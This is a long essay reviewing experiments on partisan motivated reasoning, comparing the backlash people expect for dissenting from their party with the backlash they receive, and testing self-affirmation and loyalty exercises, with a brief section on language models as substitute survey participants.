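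Participants who expected to defend their party affiliation moved towards their party's position, while those who expected to defend their opinion answered much like participants who expected to defend nothing. Both of the first two groups expected to explain themselves, so the shift came from being reminded of the party rather than from an audience alone. The reminder may have made people afraid of looking disloyal, but it may also have evoked pride in the party or brought its position to mind. The researchers did not tell anyone whether fellow members would be harsh or forgiving.

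Among the experiments that vary the stakes, only the Penn State study compared what the same people said in a live group they could disagree with and what they wrote in secret, but it did not measure how they read the evidence. The table task measures that precisely, but the mask study varied only the money at stake. Combining the two methods would provide the direct test that the social-cost explanation still lacks. If partisans who expected punishment for dissent read unwelcome tables worse than those who expected tolerance, but read welcome tables no worse, neither learning from their party nor wanting to cheer for it would easily explain the difference.

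### Language models as substitute participants

These experiments are slow and expensive, and some researchers have begun to use large language models in place of survey participants. Pate and colleagues tested whether this works for motivated reasoning. They took four published studies with 8,558 human participants in total, including the one on the energy law, and gave the same texts and questions to ten models from five developers, without telling the models to play a particular kind of person.

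The researchers then checked whether the experimental conditions that raised or lowered people's support for a policy did the same to the models' answers. Their measure runs from −1, when people and models rank the conditions in opposite order, through 0, when the rankings are unrelated, to 1, when they are identical. In 18 of the 40 comparisons, the models declined to answer too often for a fair test. Of the other 22, only three showed a clear positive relationship, and the highest was 0.53. The models also poorly matched people's ratings of how strong the arguments were.

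It is not very surprising that a model with no assigned party did not defend one. When the researchers added demographic details for some models on one of the studies, the results supported the same conclusion. But they also cite other research in which models with assigned political identities did show biases resembling motivated reasoning. They tested mostly small or older models, such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, and more capable models might behave differently.

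For now, a researcher who tested a payment or a reassuring message on such models could easily misjudge how people would respond. Even if a model reproduced the human averages, that wouldn't show what motivates people's answers, because the model could have learned how partisans usually answer without having any friendships at risk.

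## Comparing the backlash people expect with the backlash they get

The experiments on stakes did not establish how much rejection people expect for breaking with their party, or whether they are right to expect it. If fellow partisans do turn against dissenters, the fear is reasonable, and telling people not to worry would mislead them.

### When groups punish openness

Groups do sometimes punish dissent. In an experiment published in 1951, the psychologist Stanley Schachter placed paid assistants in discussion clubs. One assistant agreed with the other members, one disagreed at first and then came to agree, and one disagreed to the end. The members liked the persistent dissenter least. But the clubs were newly formed, so members had no record of his loyalty to weigh against his dissent.

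Just listening to the other side may even make someone better liked. In *Seek and Ye Shall Be Fine* (2021), Heltzel and Laurin report that North Americans generally liked political allies who tried to understand opponents' views. The effect was large (d = 0.83, across 4,231 participants).

Heltzel (2023) describes one of these experiments in a doctoral dissertation. The 233 participants read about two people who shared their view on an issue such as immigration. One sometimes watched news anchors who took the opposite view, and the other hardly ever did. Participants preferred the one who watched, who seemed more tolerant, cooperative and rational. But they also suspected that this person might change sides or was making bad views look respectable, and those suspicions made them like the person less. In another experiment, the preference for an ally who was open to opposing views fell from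 d = 0.88 to 0.30 when those views were extreme.

Mohamed Hussein and Christian Wheeler found that openness can also damage a reputation. *In a Polarized World, an Open Mind Can Hurt Your Reputation* (Gelfand, 2024) describes one of their studies, in which participants imagined talking to John, a member of their own party who was either willing or unwilling to follow the social media account of Sam, a member of the other party. Between 55% and 60% of participants considered Sam immoral and thought badly of John for being willing to follow him. Those who did not consider Sam immoral did not hold John's willingness against him.

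In these experiments, participants admired John for hearing the same views from a member of his own party, or from someone whose party they didn't know. According to Columbia Business School, participants penalized John for listening to the other party whether he read an article or went to a rally, and whether he was listening to a stranger or the president. They penalized him less if they learned something personal about the opponent, or if the opponent was not typical of the other party.

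The two sets of results are fairly consistent. Heltzel's participants read about news anchors with a certain view on immigration, with no mention of a party. Heltzel also notes that people were less keen on allies who engaged with opponents in general than on those who engaged with opposing views on a single policy. Partisans seem to admire an ally who considers an opposing argument but distrust one who pays attention to members of the other party.

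Heltzel's participants suspected that the open-minded ally might change their mind, and this counted against the ally. Someone who has actually moved away from the party should therefore expect a cooler reception than someone who has only listened.

### Some people predict and others react

Spelman and colleagues measured how cool that reception is and how cool people expect it to be. All the studies in their research, now published in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*, use the design of their experiment with 500 partisans. "Predictors" estimate how a fellow partisan would respond to their change of mind, and "reactors" say how they respond to a fellow partisan who changes their mind.

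In that first study, each person considered an issue on which they agreed with their party. For example, a Republican who wanted to protect gun ownership might have to imagine coming to favour restrictions, and then predict how much another Republican would exclude, ignore, reject, disrespect and criticise them. Other Republicans said how much they would do these things to someone who had switched.

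Predictors expected a backlash of 3.95, but reactors reported 2.59. This gap was about the same for Democrats and Republicans, and for all three issues. Across all ten studies, the average difference was d = 0.87.

Neither group in the first study was dealing with a real person, and switching sides completely is unusual. The later studies addressed both problems.

### Live pairs

For the second study, Spelman and colleagues paired 278 people online with a partner from the same party who shared their view on one of the three issues. The partners chatted for five minutes, taking turns asking questions to get to know each other. The researchers then told one partner, the reactor, that the other, the predictor, had recently watched a balanced video about the issue. They said the video had moved the predictor one point away from the party's position on a seven-point scale, though the predictor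 still agreed with the party. Nobody had watched a video, but the predictors knew what the reactors were told and predicted how they would respond.

Even for this slight shift, predictors expected sanctions of 3.14 on average, while reactors reported 2.02, on a measure that now also covered liking, respect and trust. Of the 139 predictors, 110 (79%) overestimated their own partner's reaction, 22 underestimated it and seven were exactly right. The 79% is weaker evidence than it looks, because predictors could not underestimate a reactor who gave the most tolerant answer to every question.

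Reactors also described in their own words how they felt, and predictors described how they thought their partner felt. Assistants who did not know the hypothesis scored these answers from −3 (very bad for the relationship) to +3 (very good). The predictors' answers averaged −0.83, while the reactors' averaged zero.

Both partners believed they would next try to get through a virtual maze together for a bonus of ten cents. Reactors could ask for a different partner, and 7.9% (11 people) did, while 18.7% of predictors (26 people) had expected them to. Reactors also decided how to split the bonus. They kept 5.18 cents on average, less than the 5.72 cents predictors had expected.

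The gap between prediction and reality was much smaller for the bonus than for the survey answers (d = 0.36 against 1.12). The bonus gap may also have little to do with dissent. The study had no comparison group in which the partner's views stayed the same, so predictors may just have been too cynical about how strangers share money. The same doubt applies to another study in Spelman and colleagues' supplement, which used a larger bonus of one dollar. Predictors expected their partners to keep 72 cents, and reactors kept 64.

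### People whose views had moved

People may mispredict the backlash when they only imagine changing their minds. Someone who is certain that abortion should be legal may feel that only a fool or a traitor could think otherwise, and so expect others to see them that way if they switched sides. Someone who has actually changed their mind knows their reasons and may expect more sympathy.

In the third study, Spelman and colleagues asked predictors to write a persuasive message in favour of the other party's position. Afterwards, about a quarter of them agreed less with their own party, by an average of 17 points on a 100-point scale. These 147 predictors expected average sanctions of 3.61, while 347 reactors reported 2.74. The gap was smaller than in the first two studies (d = 0.53) but still clear.

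The size of the gap did not depend on how far people had moved. However, the researchers counted any decrease as a change of mind, so a few of these changes may have been just imprecise clicks on a slider. Reactors also knew that the writing task had prompted the change, which gave the dissenter an excuse that dissenters outside the study might not have.

People who change their minds easily could also worry about rejection. To check this, the researchers contacted the 147 predictors again two months later, and 93 took part. The researchers reminded some in detail that their views had shifted, and told the others only that they had been in an earlier study. All 93 predicted how a fellow partisan would react to their part in that study. Those given the detailed reminder expected sanctions of 3.40. The others expected 2.31, which was not clearly different from what reactors had reported.

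This makes it less likely that the predictors were just anxious people. But as Spelman and colleagues acknowledge, people without the reminder had little reason to expect rejection. The comparison shows that people expect more rejection for dissenting than for taking part in a survey, which is not very surprising.

### Abortion and postal deliveries

People often expect harsher judgment from others than they get, and the perception gap could be one more example of this, with no special connection to parties. Spelman and colleagues tested this possibility in three studies (4a, 4b and 4c).

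In Study 4a, some of the 393 participants considered abortion, immigration or guns. Others considered whether the postal service should deliver five or six days a week, whether to include emojis in weather alerts, or in what order the White House should hang its presidential portraits. The researchers made clear that the other person had started out with the same opinion as the participant, so a change of mind always meant disagreeing with that person.

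People care more about abortion than about emojis, so the two sets of issues differed in more than partisanship. Studies 4b and 4c, with 282 and 596 participants, therefore used the same two issues for everyone, digital gambling and the government's use of AI for surveillance. The researchers told some participants that the vast majority of each party was on opposite sides of the issue, and told others that it did not divide the parties. These are the average levels of rejection on the seven-point scale:

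| Study and type of issue | Expected | Reported | Gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 4a, partisan | 4.68 | 2.87 | 1.81 |
| 4a, non-partisan | 2.48 | 1.67 | 0.81 |
| 4b, described as partisan | 4.54 | 2.56 | 1.98 |
| 4b, described as non-partisan | 3.08 | 2.18 | 0.90 |
| 4c, described as partisan | 4.42 | 2.74 | 1.68 |
| 4c, described as non-partisan | 3.13 | 2.10 | 1.03 |

In all three studies, the gap was larger on partisan issues, but the gap on non-partisan issues was about half that size or slightly more. A good part of the perception gap therefore seems to be ordinary social pessimism.

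The table also gives an estimate of how much more rejection dissenters face when an issue is partisan. In Study 4c, describing an issue as partisan increased the rejection reactors reported by 0.64 points. Predictors correctly expected an increase, but they put it at 1.29 points, about twice as much.

In Study 4a, participants also rated how the dissenter would come across on a scale from −3 to +3, where zero was neutral. On partisan issues, reactors rated the dissenter slightly negatively, at −0.25 on average, while predictors expected −1.05. In Kellogg Insight's *Bucking the Party Line May Not Be as Perilous as People Think* (2026), Spelman also emphasises that the costs of dissent are real, though smaller than people think.

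These results also show that guessing can't fully explain why people expect more backlash than they get. People who have no idea how others will react may choose a number near the middle of the scale. Since most reactors answer near the bottom, such guesses will be too high on average even if nobody is afraid. Guessing should therefore have produced the largest gap on non-partisan issues, where reactors were closest to the bottom, but the gap there was smaller.

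### Fear of looking disloyal

In a study of 401 people, Spelman and colleagues told predictors how strongly their partner felt about abortion, to test whether predictors overestimated rejection because they imagined someone with extreme views. Predictors with a moderate partner estimated the strength of that partner's view at 72 out of 100, close to the true average of 74, but they still overestimated rejection by about as much as predictors with an extreme partner.

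Spelman and colleagues think people make this mistake because they misjudge how others will interpret a change of mind. They draw on research by Jacquie Vorauer and colleagues into signal amplification bias, the tendency to overestimate how much others learn about us from our behaviour. A shy man may think a small friendly gesture has made his feelings for someone obvious, when she has hardly noticed it. Similarly, a Democrat who voices doubts about gun bans may feel she has put her loyalty in question, when her friends have only learned what she thinks about guns.

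Spelman and colleagues suggest that evolution may have favoured this tendency because exclusion from the group could once be fatal, so overestimating the risk was safer than underestimating it. This explains why people might be careful, but not fully why they would be wrong, since people can insure their houses without believing that a fire is likely.

To test the loyalty explanation, the researchers asked predictors how loyal to the party they would seem after changing their minds, and asked reactors how loyal the dissenter seemed. They then used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of the gap between expected and actual rejection could be attributed to the difference in loyalty ratings. In Study 4a, on partisan issues, predictors expected to score 3.08 for loyalty and reactors gave 3.76, a difference of 0.68. Each one-point drop in loyalty went with 0.55 points more rejection, so the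 analysis attributes about 0.37 points (0.68 × 0.55) of the 1.81-point gap to loyalty. On non-partisan issues, the difference in loyalty was only 0.10, which accounts for 0.06 points of rejection.

This pattern is called moderated mediation because the effect through loyalty is stronger under one condition than another. It would explain why the perception gap is larger on partisan issues. The pattern also appeared in Study 4b, where the effect through loyalty was 0.70 points when the researchers described the issue as partisan and 0.05 when they did not.

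Study 4c, which was larger and preregistered, did not show this pattern. Predictors again expected to look less loyal than they actually did, but they made this mistake at least as much on non-partisan issues, where loyalty accounted for 0.44 points of rejection, as on partisan ones, where it accounted for 0.33. The perception gap was still larger on partisan issues, so something other than loyalty must have produced the difference.

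Spelman and colleagues point out that predictors in Study 4c were less inclined to believe the researchers when told that an issue was non-partisan. If they suspected that the parties actually disagreed, they would have worried about loyalty in both conditions. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers thought of it after seeing the result, so it needs its own test.

Even where the loyalty explanation worked, it accounted for only a fifth to about a third of the gap on partisan issues. The analysis also relies on correlations. A gloomy person may expect others both to think her disloyal and to reject her, without the first expectation causing the second. In Study 4a, participants answered the questions about rejection before the ones about loyalty, so their earlier answers may have influenced the later ones. Spelman and colleagues ran a stronger test in their fifth study, where they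 changed how loyal people felt and then measured how much rejection they expected.

### Whether reactors tell the truth

Reactors may be less tolerant than they say, since few people like to tell a researcher that they would shun someone over a single opinion. If so, the predictors may have been more accurate than the averages suggest, and the perception gap could be an illusion.

Spelman and colleagues offer the maze task as one check, arguing that people with money at stake act on their real feelings. A reactor who disliked the dissenter could ask for someone else or keep more of the bonus, and few did. But the stakes were only ten cents, so looking generous cost almost nothing. Someone who wants to win at a maze also has little reason to replace a pleasant partner over a slight shift on immigration. The task shows that reactors would work with a dissenter, but not that they respected one.

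Spelman and colleagues also ran a study with 693 people that removed the need for reactors to describe themselves. A third group predicted how a fellow partisan would react to someone called Sam, another member of their party who had switched sides. People may be franker about the intolerance of others than about their own. The average answers were:

| Question | Rejection |
|---|---:|
| How would a fellow partisan react to your change of mind? | 4.06 |
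| How would a fellow partisan react to Sam's change of mind? | 3.58 |
| How would you react to a fellow partisan's change of mind? | 2.75 |

The researchers conclude that the gap isn't just a result of reactors trying to look good, because people expected more rejection for themselves than for Sam. But that difference was only 0.48 points (d = 0.32), just over a third of the original gap of 1.31.

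If the answers about Sam are closest to the truth, reactors overstated their own tolerance and people overestimate the backlash only modestly. If the reactors were honest, people were also wrong about how Sam would fare. Most of the gap then comes from thinking that fellow partisans are intolerant in general, and fears about one's own loyalty explain only the last half-point. The study doesn't establish which reading is right, because the answers about Sam are also predictions. Either way, signal amplification bias is smaller than the headline figure of d = 0.87 suggests.

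### Friends, audiences and a harsh minority

Every participant was American, and nearly all were judging strangers or someone they had known for five minutes. A friend has more reason to forgive a dissenter than a stranger does, since breaking off a friendship hurts both people. But a friend may also take the dissent more personally. Spelman and colleagues say that the gap between expected and actual backlash could be larger or smaller in close relationships.

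The reactors also responded with no other party members watching. Real backlash often has an audience, and people may join a public condemnation to protect their own standing, even if they don't object to the dissenter. Heltzel cites an experiment in which partisans spent more time on their own side's views, and less on their opponents', when they believed allies were watching. People who tolerate a dissenter in private may therefore not do so in a group chat or at a party meeting.

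An average can also hide a few people who punish dissent severely. Suppose a woman has ten colleagues from her own party, nine of whom would react at a mild 2 on the seven-point scale and one at 7. Their average is 2.5, close to what reactors reported in the first study. If the colleague who would react at 7 is her manager, she has good reason to be careful, and hearing about the average would not help her.

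The chance of losing at least one acquaintance also rises with the number who find out. In the live pairs, 7.9% of reactors asked for a new partner. If each of 20 acquaintances independently had that chance of dropping a dissenter, the chance of losing at least one would be about 81%. The true figure may be lower, because some reactors may have wanted a new partner for other reasons.

Harsh people can also be the most visible. Heltzel found that US senators' tweets received more likes and retweets when they dismissed opponents than when they engaged with them, although most people prefer engagement. Much of that feedback came from a small group of very active users with unusual attitudes. Someone who learns what their party thinks from social media will see many more of these people than a random sample would include.

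The studies by Spelman and colleagues asked predictors about another member of their party, not the harshest one, so their predictions were still mistaken. But in real life a person may need to know how the harshest member would react and how much power that member has. Honest reassurance would have to describe the spread of reactions as well as the average.

### From expecting rejection to staying quiet

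Exaggerated expectations matter most if they change what people do. In the pilot survey, expecting harsh reactions was only weakly linked to keeping quiet. According to the supplement by Spelman and colleagues, the question on silence asked whether people had become less or more willing to share their views on the topic since changing their minds, with 4 meaning no difference. The average was 3.88, so as a group they had become only slightly less willing.

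The researchers argue that the survey probably understates the link between expected sanctions and silence, since the most fearful people would not admit to a change of mind. Their later study asked people to imagine changing their mind about abortion, and the correlation was again 0.22. Predictors were no more willing to speak up when told that their partner held moderate views than when told that the partner was extreme.

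Study 4a provides stronger evidence because it randomly assigned people an issue to consider. Predictors rated themselves more likely to keep a change of mind private on partisan issues (an average of 4.68 on a seven-point scale) than on non-partisan ones (3.75). Spelman and colleagues attribute the difference to fears about loyalty and rejection, and their statistical model is consistent with that. But people may also avoid talking about abortion because the conversation would be long and unpleasant, even with someone who would never reject them.

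### Similar mistakes in other conversations

People also misjudge conversations in which they have no loyalty to prove. Wald, Kardas and Epley report in *Misplaced Divides?* (2024) that discussing political disagreements with strangers went better than people expected, and that people were especially pessimistic about talking to someone who disagreed with them. A Democrat who argues with a Republican isn't betraying anyone, so signal amplification about loyalty can't explain this pessimism. It is more like the gap Spelman and colleagues found for postal deliveries.

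Measuring a conversation's pleasantness is also different from measuring rejection. A conversation with an opponent can go well because neither person expected agreement, while a friend who expected it may be disappointed. The result supports the idea that people are too pessimistic about disagreement in general, but it doesn't show how their own party would treat them if they disagreed with it.

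Heltzel looked for a similar mistake among allies. In two studies, with 586 and 667 Americans, participants watched a text conversation between two people who shared their politics. One of the two, Jordan, described either making an effort to hear opposing views or avoiding them, and then suggested meeting up. Some participants imagined that they had received the invitation and said how likely they were to accept. Others estimated how likely the other person in the conversation was to accept. These are the average answers:

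| Study and scale | Who decides | Jordan listens to opponents | Jordan avoids opponents |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| First study, −100 to 100 | The participant | 63 | 45 |
| First study, −100 to 100 | An ally | 58 | 61 |
| Second study, 0 to 100 | The participant | 80 | 73 |
| Second study, 0 to 100 | An ally | 67 | 74 |

Participants preferred the Jordan who listened, but they didn't expect their allies to agree. In the second study, they expected allies to prefer the Jordan who avoided opponents. If people act on this mistake, they may avoid opposing views to please friends who would have thought better of them for listening. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance, in which most members of a group privately disagree with a norm but follow it because each thinks the others support it.

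These studies have the same weakness as those by Spelman and colleagues: participants may have presented themselves as more open-minded than they are. They also concern listening, which is a milder offence than changing sides. But Heltzel cites a student survey with similar results. About 60% said they were afraid to express openness to other political ideas because of how their peers might respond. Yet two thirds said that if another student said something offensive, they would ask questions to understand it better.

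Heltzel suspected that people misjudge their allies because they think the country is more divided than it is. In a further study, 362 people watched a video that presented Americans as either deeply divided or less divided than most people believe. The second video lowered their estimates of how much partisans disagree with and dislike each other, but it did not detectably change how they expected an ally to respond to Jordan. With only about 43 people in each condition, the study could easily have missed a small effect.

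## Experiments that affirm personal worth or group loyalty

Heltzel used a video to try to change what people expected of their allies. Other psychologists have tried making people feel more secure without telling them anything new about their party. If someone misreads a study because it threatens their self-respect or their place in the group, strengthening the one under threat should help them read it more fairly.

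### The writing exercise

In 1988, the psychologist Claude Steele proposed that people need to feel that they are good and capable overall, and that this feeling has many sources. Someone who feels threatened in one part of life can therefore make up for it in another. Suppose a supporter of the death penalty reads a study that found executions don't deter murder. He can protect his self-respect by finding fault with the study, but he has less need to if he has just been thinking about what a good friend he is.

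Researchers usually test self-affirmation theory with a short writing exercise. Participants pick the value or trait that matters most to them, such as creativity or their relationships with friends, and describe a time when it was important to them and made them feel good about themselves. The list of choices leaves out politics because the exercise is meant to remind people that their worth doesn't depend on the disputed issue. A control group typically lists everything they ate and drank over the past day or two. The control task is deliberately dull because students tend to turn almost any writing about themselves into an affirmation.

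Two older lines of research suggest that the exercise shouldn't work. Cognitive dissonance theory holds that people are uncomfortable when their beliefs conflict, and remembering a friendship doesn't resolve a conflict between a belief and a study. Research on self-esteem found that people who think well of themselves are harder to persuade, so raising someone's self-esteem might make them more stubborn.

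The affirmation exercise is aimed at self-worth, but it could also ease a fear of rejection. Someone who writes about close friends may be reminded that they would still have friends if other party members rejected them. So even if affirmation reduces bias, that doesn't show which of the two motives was causing it.

### Early successes with students

Cohen, Aronson and Steele (2000), in *When Beliefs Yield to Evidence*, tested the theory on 72 students who felt strongly about the death penalty, 47 for it and 25 against. The researchers told the students that the study was about memory. Each student first wrote about either a valued trait or recent meals, supposedly to test personal memory, and then read a scientific article they would later have to recall.

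The experimenter offered the students a choice between an article on linguistics and one on the death penalty, but gave them all the death penalty article. When two students asked for linguistics, the experimenter pretended that an assistant had lost that article. The researchers had written two versions of the death penalty article, which described the same methods but reported opposite results, and each student read the one that contradicted their own view. Supporters, for example, read that murder rates had risen in 12 of 14 states after those states adopted the death penalty.

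Students who had written about a valued trait found the article more persuasive, and a second study had the same result. In a third, supporters and opponents of abortion rights read a debate between two activists. Affirmed participants were more critical of the activist on their own side and were less confident in their views afterward than the others. Sherman and Cohen (2002) add in a review that everyone became more confident after reading the debate, but that the increase was smaller among affirmed participants.

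The affirmed students were easier to persuade, but this doesn't show that they weighed evidence correctly, because nobody can say how much a made-up article should have changed their minds. Affirmation might just have made them more agreeable. The abortion study makes that less likely, because agreeable people would not have become harsher on their own side's activist.

### When the exercise works and when it backfires

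In *Bridging the Partisan Divide*, Cohen, Sherman and colleagues (2007) argued that affirmation should help only when a situation brings the threatened identity to mind. In a pilot study, they had students read a report suggesting that American foreign policy had helped create the conditions for the attacks of September 11, 2001. For some students, the experimenter wore a small American flag pin and said the study was about current events. For others, she wore a white lab coat and said it was about rational judgment.

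Patriotic students generally rated the report lower than unpatriotic ones did, and patriotism explained a quarter of the variation in ratings. This link disappeared only among students who saw the flag pin and had written about living up to an important value. It remained among those who saw the lab coat, whatever they had written. So emphasizing rationality did not remove the bias, which is consistent with Kahan's warning about telling people to be objective.

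The main results were barely statistically significant (p = 0.04 and p = 0.047). The comparison group was also unusual, because its students wrote about a time they had failed to live up to an important value. This may have made them more defensive, which could explain part of the difference between the groups. However, patriotic and unpatriotic students who saw the lab coat disagreed about the report even after writing about a success.

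Cohen and colleagues then studied negotiations over abortion law. Affirmed negotiators conceded more than unaffirmed ones when the researchers had drawn attention to their convictions, but less when the researchers had emphasized compromise. The theory can explain both results: affirmation reduces people's need to prove their worth, whether by holding firm when told to stand by their principles or by being reasonable when told to compromise.

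Sherman (2009), in *Affirmed yet unaware*, counts this among several cases in which affirmation made matters worse, along with a finding that affirmation can lead people to think less deeply about what they read. If so, anyone using the exercise in a real dispute has to know which virtue the situation encourages people to display, and that could differ between two people in the same dispute.

In *Seeing the Other Side*, Binning, Sherman and colleagues (2010) studied affirmation in the context of the 2008 presidential election. They reasoned that party supporters feel pressure to adhere to their party's core beliefs, and that affirmation would relieve some of that pressure. Several studies, including this one, reported promising results among partisans.

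### Graphs compared with affirmation

Most of these experiments gave every participant the same unwelcome information. In the three experiments in *The roles of information deficits and identity threat*, Nyhan and Reifler (2017) randomly chose who did the affirmation exercise and, separately, who saw a graph of the facts. They did this to test whether people held false beliefs because they lacked information or because the truth was threatening.

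The first experiment, in October 2008, used a sample of 1,000 people built to resemble the American public. It concerned the "surge", the extra troops that President Bush had sent to Iraq in 2007. Insurgent attacks fell sharply afterwards, which was awkward for people who wanted the United States to withdraw. The second, with 472 people in February 2011, concerned job growth during the previous year under President Obama, which was awkward for his critics. The third, with 359 people recruited as Republicans later that year, concerned rising global temperatures.

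Affirmation without a graph did best in the groups below. The figures are the researchers' estimates of how many people would hold the false or unsupported belief:

| Group and belief | Neither | Affirmation alone | Graph alone |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Supporters of withdrawal: attacks in Iraq had not fallen | 56% | 40% | 33% |
| Less committed Republicans: temperatures had not risen | 49% | 29% | 10% |
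| Less committed Republicans: global warming is an unproven theory | 65% | 45% | 41% |

The graphs were more effective in every row and reduced misperceptions in all three experiments. In the temperature experiment, a paragraph of text with the same information had no clear effect. Similarly, in the prayer-room study, percentages inside the table helped far more than a written explanation below it.

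The results for affirmation are weaker than the table suggests. Among the less committed Republicans, the effects of affirmation could be due to chance. Nyhan and Reifler had expected strong Republicans to find the facts more threatening, but affirmation alone did not clearly help them. In the jobs experiment, affirmation did not have the expected effect on Obama's critics as a whole. The researchers then looked separately at critics who considered the economy the country's most important issue, and found that affirmation reduced the estimated share who were wrong from 93% to 69%. They call this result exploratory, and it rests on only some of the 224 people who saw no graph.

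People who did the affirmation exercise without seeing a graph had no new evidence, so any gain in accuracy must have come from recalling something, guessing better or becoming more willing to admit what they already suspected. Nyhan and Reifler think some people may already be dimly aware of the facts but uncomfortable acknowledging them. In the jobs experiment, affirmed critics who cared most about the economy took about five seconds longer to answer, which suggests more thought, although the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

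Comparing people who saw a graph with and without affirmation tests whether affirmation makes people read evidence more fairly. Among supporters of withdrawal, 38% of those who received affirmation and saw the graph were wrong about Iraq, slightly more than the 33% of those who only saw the graph. In the jobs experiment, affirmation made almost no difference to people who saw the graph. The only encouraging result was among strong Republicans who saw the temperature graph. Without affirmation, 48% of them still called global warming an unproven theory, compared with 33% with affirmation, but this difference could also be due to chance.

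### Pooling the experiments

Other researchers were having similar trouble. In 2018, one of them asked colleagues for unpublished studies of self-affirmation and politics, whatever the results. Eight teams combined 11 experiments, including the three by Nyhan and Reifler. The experiments measured outcomes such as belief in conspiracy theories, dislike of the other party, and ratings of news sources.

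The teams converted every outcome to a scale from 0 to 1 and looked for an effect among the people who should have felt most threatened, such as strong partisans. The average extra effect of affirmation in those groups was 0.00, with a 95% interval from −0.011 to 0.006. If such different outcomes can be averaged, this result is consistent with an average effect of at most about one hundredth of the scale. Affirmation also had no overall effect across participants.

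A collection that starts with unpublished work is likely to over-represent failures, just as journals over-represent successes. But the earlier successes had mostly come from small samples, and the conditions under which affirmation worked kept changing from study to study, which is common when researchers search noisy data for an effect. One earlier experiment had even found that affirmation pushed people further apart on the environment, strengthening environmental motives among those who already had green views and weakening them among the rest.

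### Why affirmation may have failed

Perhaps the participants did not feel threatened. In theory, affirmation helps people cope with a threat, but few political studies have deliberately created one. The eight teams argue that strong partisans feel threatened by political questions anyway. But if that threat were enough, affirmation should have helped the strong partisans in their experiments.

The exercise may also have been too weak. The students in the death penalty study sat in a laboratory with an experimenter. They described several experiences and turned one into a short story, which took up to 13 minutes. In their first experiment, Nyhan and Reifler asked an online panel for a few sentences. They acknowledge that inattention may have reduced the effect, and that affirmation may be too weak to matter when people have clear information in front of them.

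Researchers rarely check whether an affirmation exercise has made people feel more secure, because asking about it could itself be affirming. In one study that measured a change in identity, affirmation weakened partisans' identification as Democrats or Republicans, but the researchers found only limited evidence that this made them less hostile to the other side.

Kotcher, who contributed one of the 11 experiments, suggests that affirmation sets off helpful and unhelpful processes at the same time. Its effects on individuals could then average out to zero, but affirmation would be of little use for producing a predictable result.

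Nyhan and Reifler also raise the possibility that people who resist corrections aren't defending their worldview. Their experiments with graphs give this some support, since many people changed their answers about a charged issue once they could see the facts clearly. But many participants were still wrong after seeing a graph, so missing information can't fully explain their errors.

Whichever explanation is right, spending a few minutes writing about a value that is important to them does not reliably make partisans more accurate. These failures are weaker evidence about whether people defend their self-worth when they read about politics, because the researchers seldom established that participants felt threatened or that the exercise relieved the threat.

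### Praising the group

If people reject evidence because it reflects badly on their group, praising the group might reduce this more than praising the individual. In an earlier experiment, devoted fans of a university sports team tended to explain a defeat in ways that flattered the team, but they did so less after writing about their university's important values.

Nauroth, Gollwitzer and colleagues (2015) compared the two kinds of praise directly in *Social Identity Threat Motivates Science-Discrediting Online Comments*. They recruited 459 video game players, mainly through student mailing lists in Germany, and measured how strongly each identified with other players. Participants solved ten anagrams chosen to make them feel they had done well, then read a summary of a study that had found violent games make people more aggressive.

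The researchers then told one group that their personal scores were above average. They told a second group that people who play video games score above average on the test and that people who don't play score below average. A third group received no feedback. Afterward, everyone could write a comment for or against the study, supposedly to help choose material for a new science blog.

Without feedback, participants who identified more strongly with other players were more likely to post a hostile comment, with each extra point on the identification scale raising the odds by about 71%. Praising players as a group removed this link. Personal praise did not, but it made hostile comments less common among both strong and weak identifiers. The estimates imply that, for someone of average identification, personal praise reduced hostile comments more than group praise did. The better kind of praise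 therefore depends on whether the aim is to calm the most committed members or to reduce hostility in general.

Neither kind of praise changed what participants thought of the research. Strong identifiers rated the study just as poorly after hearing that players were clever as they did without feedback, and the comments they wrote were no different in content. The praise affected only whether people attacked the study in public. The same division between speech and belief appeared in the headline experiment, where thinking about the party's approval changed what people wanted to share.

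The timing of the praise may be partly responsible. Participants received it after reading the summary, so it could affect their later ratings but not their first reading. The experiment also provides little evidence about fear of rejection, because a player who attacks the study is defending other players, and no participant had to risk those players' disapproval.

### Listing loyal or disloyal acts

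A loyalty affirmation is meant to reduce people's fear of looking disloyal to their group. People list what they have done for the group before they consider how it will react to their dissent. Spelman and colleagues tested such an exercise in their fifth study because they thought this fear partly explains why people overestimate the rejection they would face.

The 620 participants were Democrats and Republicans who said they had moved away in the past year from their party's usual view on an issue such as immigration, abortion or guns. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups. One group of predictors listed the three most significant things they had done to support their party, such as donating to a campaign. A second group of predictors listed three things they had done against it, such as voting for another party's candidate. The third group, the reactors, listed nothing.

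Everyone then rated their own loyalty to the party. Predictors estimated how another member would respond to their actual change of mind, and reactors said how they felt about a member who had changed in this way. These are the averages on seven-point scales, where 4 is neutral for liking:

| | Predictors who listed loyal acts | Predictors who listed disloyal acts | Reactors |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
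| Own loyalty to the party | 5.70 | 4.91 | 5.45 |
| Loyalty of the dissenter, expected or reported | 4.64 | 4.13 | 4.82 |
| Rejection, expected or reported | 3.33 | 3.87 | 2.36 |
| Liking, expected or reported | 4.33 | 3.89 | 4.74 |

People who listed loyal acts overestimated rejection by 0.97 points, and people who listed disloyal acts overestimated it by 1.51. The difference of 0.54 is a fairly small effect, with a d of about 0.36. Spelman and colleagues report 0.29, apparently because their formula also counts the reactors. Both parties showed the same pattern. When Spelman and colleagues compared each prediction with reactions to the same topic, the errors after listing loyal and disloyal acts were 1.04 and 1.49 among Republicans, and 0.94 and 1.60 among Democrats.

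In the ratings of liking, even people who had just listed their disloyal acts expected a nearly neutral reception, and reactors mildly liked the dissenter on average. Many of these participants worried more about a cool response than about losing a friend.

The exercise seems to have worked partly as the researchers intended. People who listed loyal acts expected to look more loyal, and in a mediation analysis this accounted for a little over 40% of the difference in expected rejection. The exercise did not detectably change how far they thought their views were from the party's.

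But the same data limit how much the fear of looking disloyal can explain. After listing loyal acts, people judged fairly accurately how loyal they would seem (4.64 against 4.82, a difference that could be due to chance). They still overestimated rejection by almost a full point, so most of that error must have had another source, perhaps the general pessimism about other people that also appeared when participants considered postal deliveries.

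### The missing comparison group

All the predictors did an exercise, so the difference of 0.54 points could have arisen because listing loyal acts reassured people, because listing disloyal acts alarmed them, or both. Cohen and colleagues had a similar problem in 2007 because they compared affirmation with writing about a failure.

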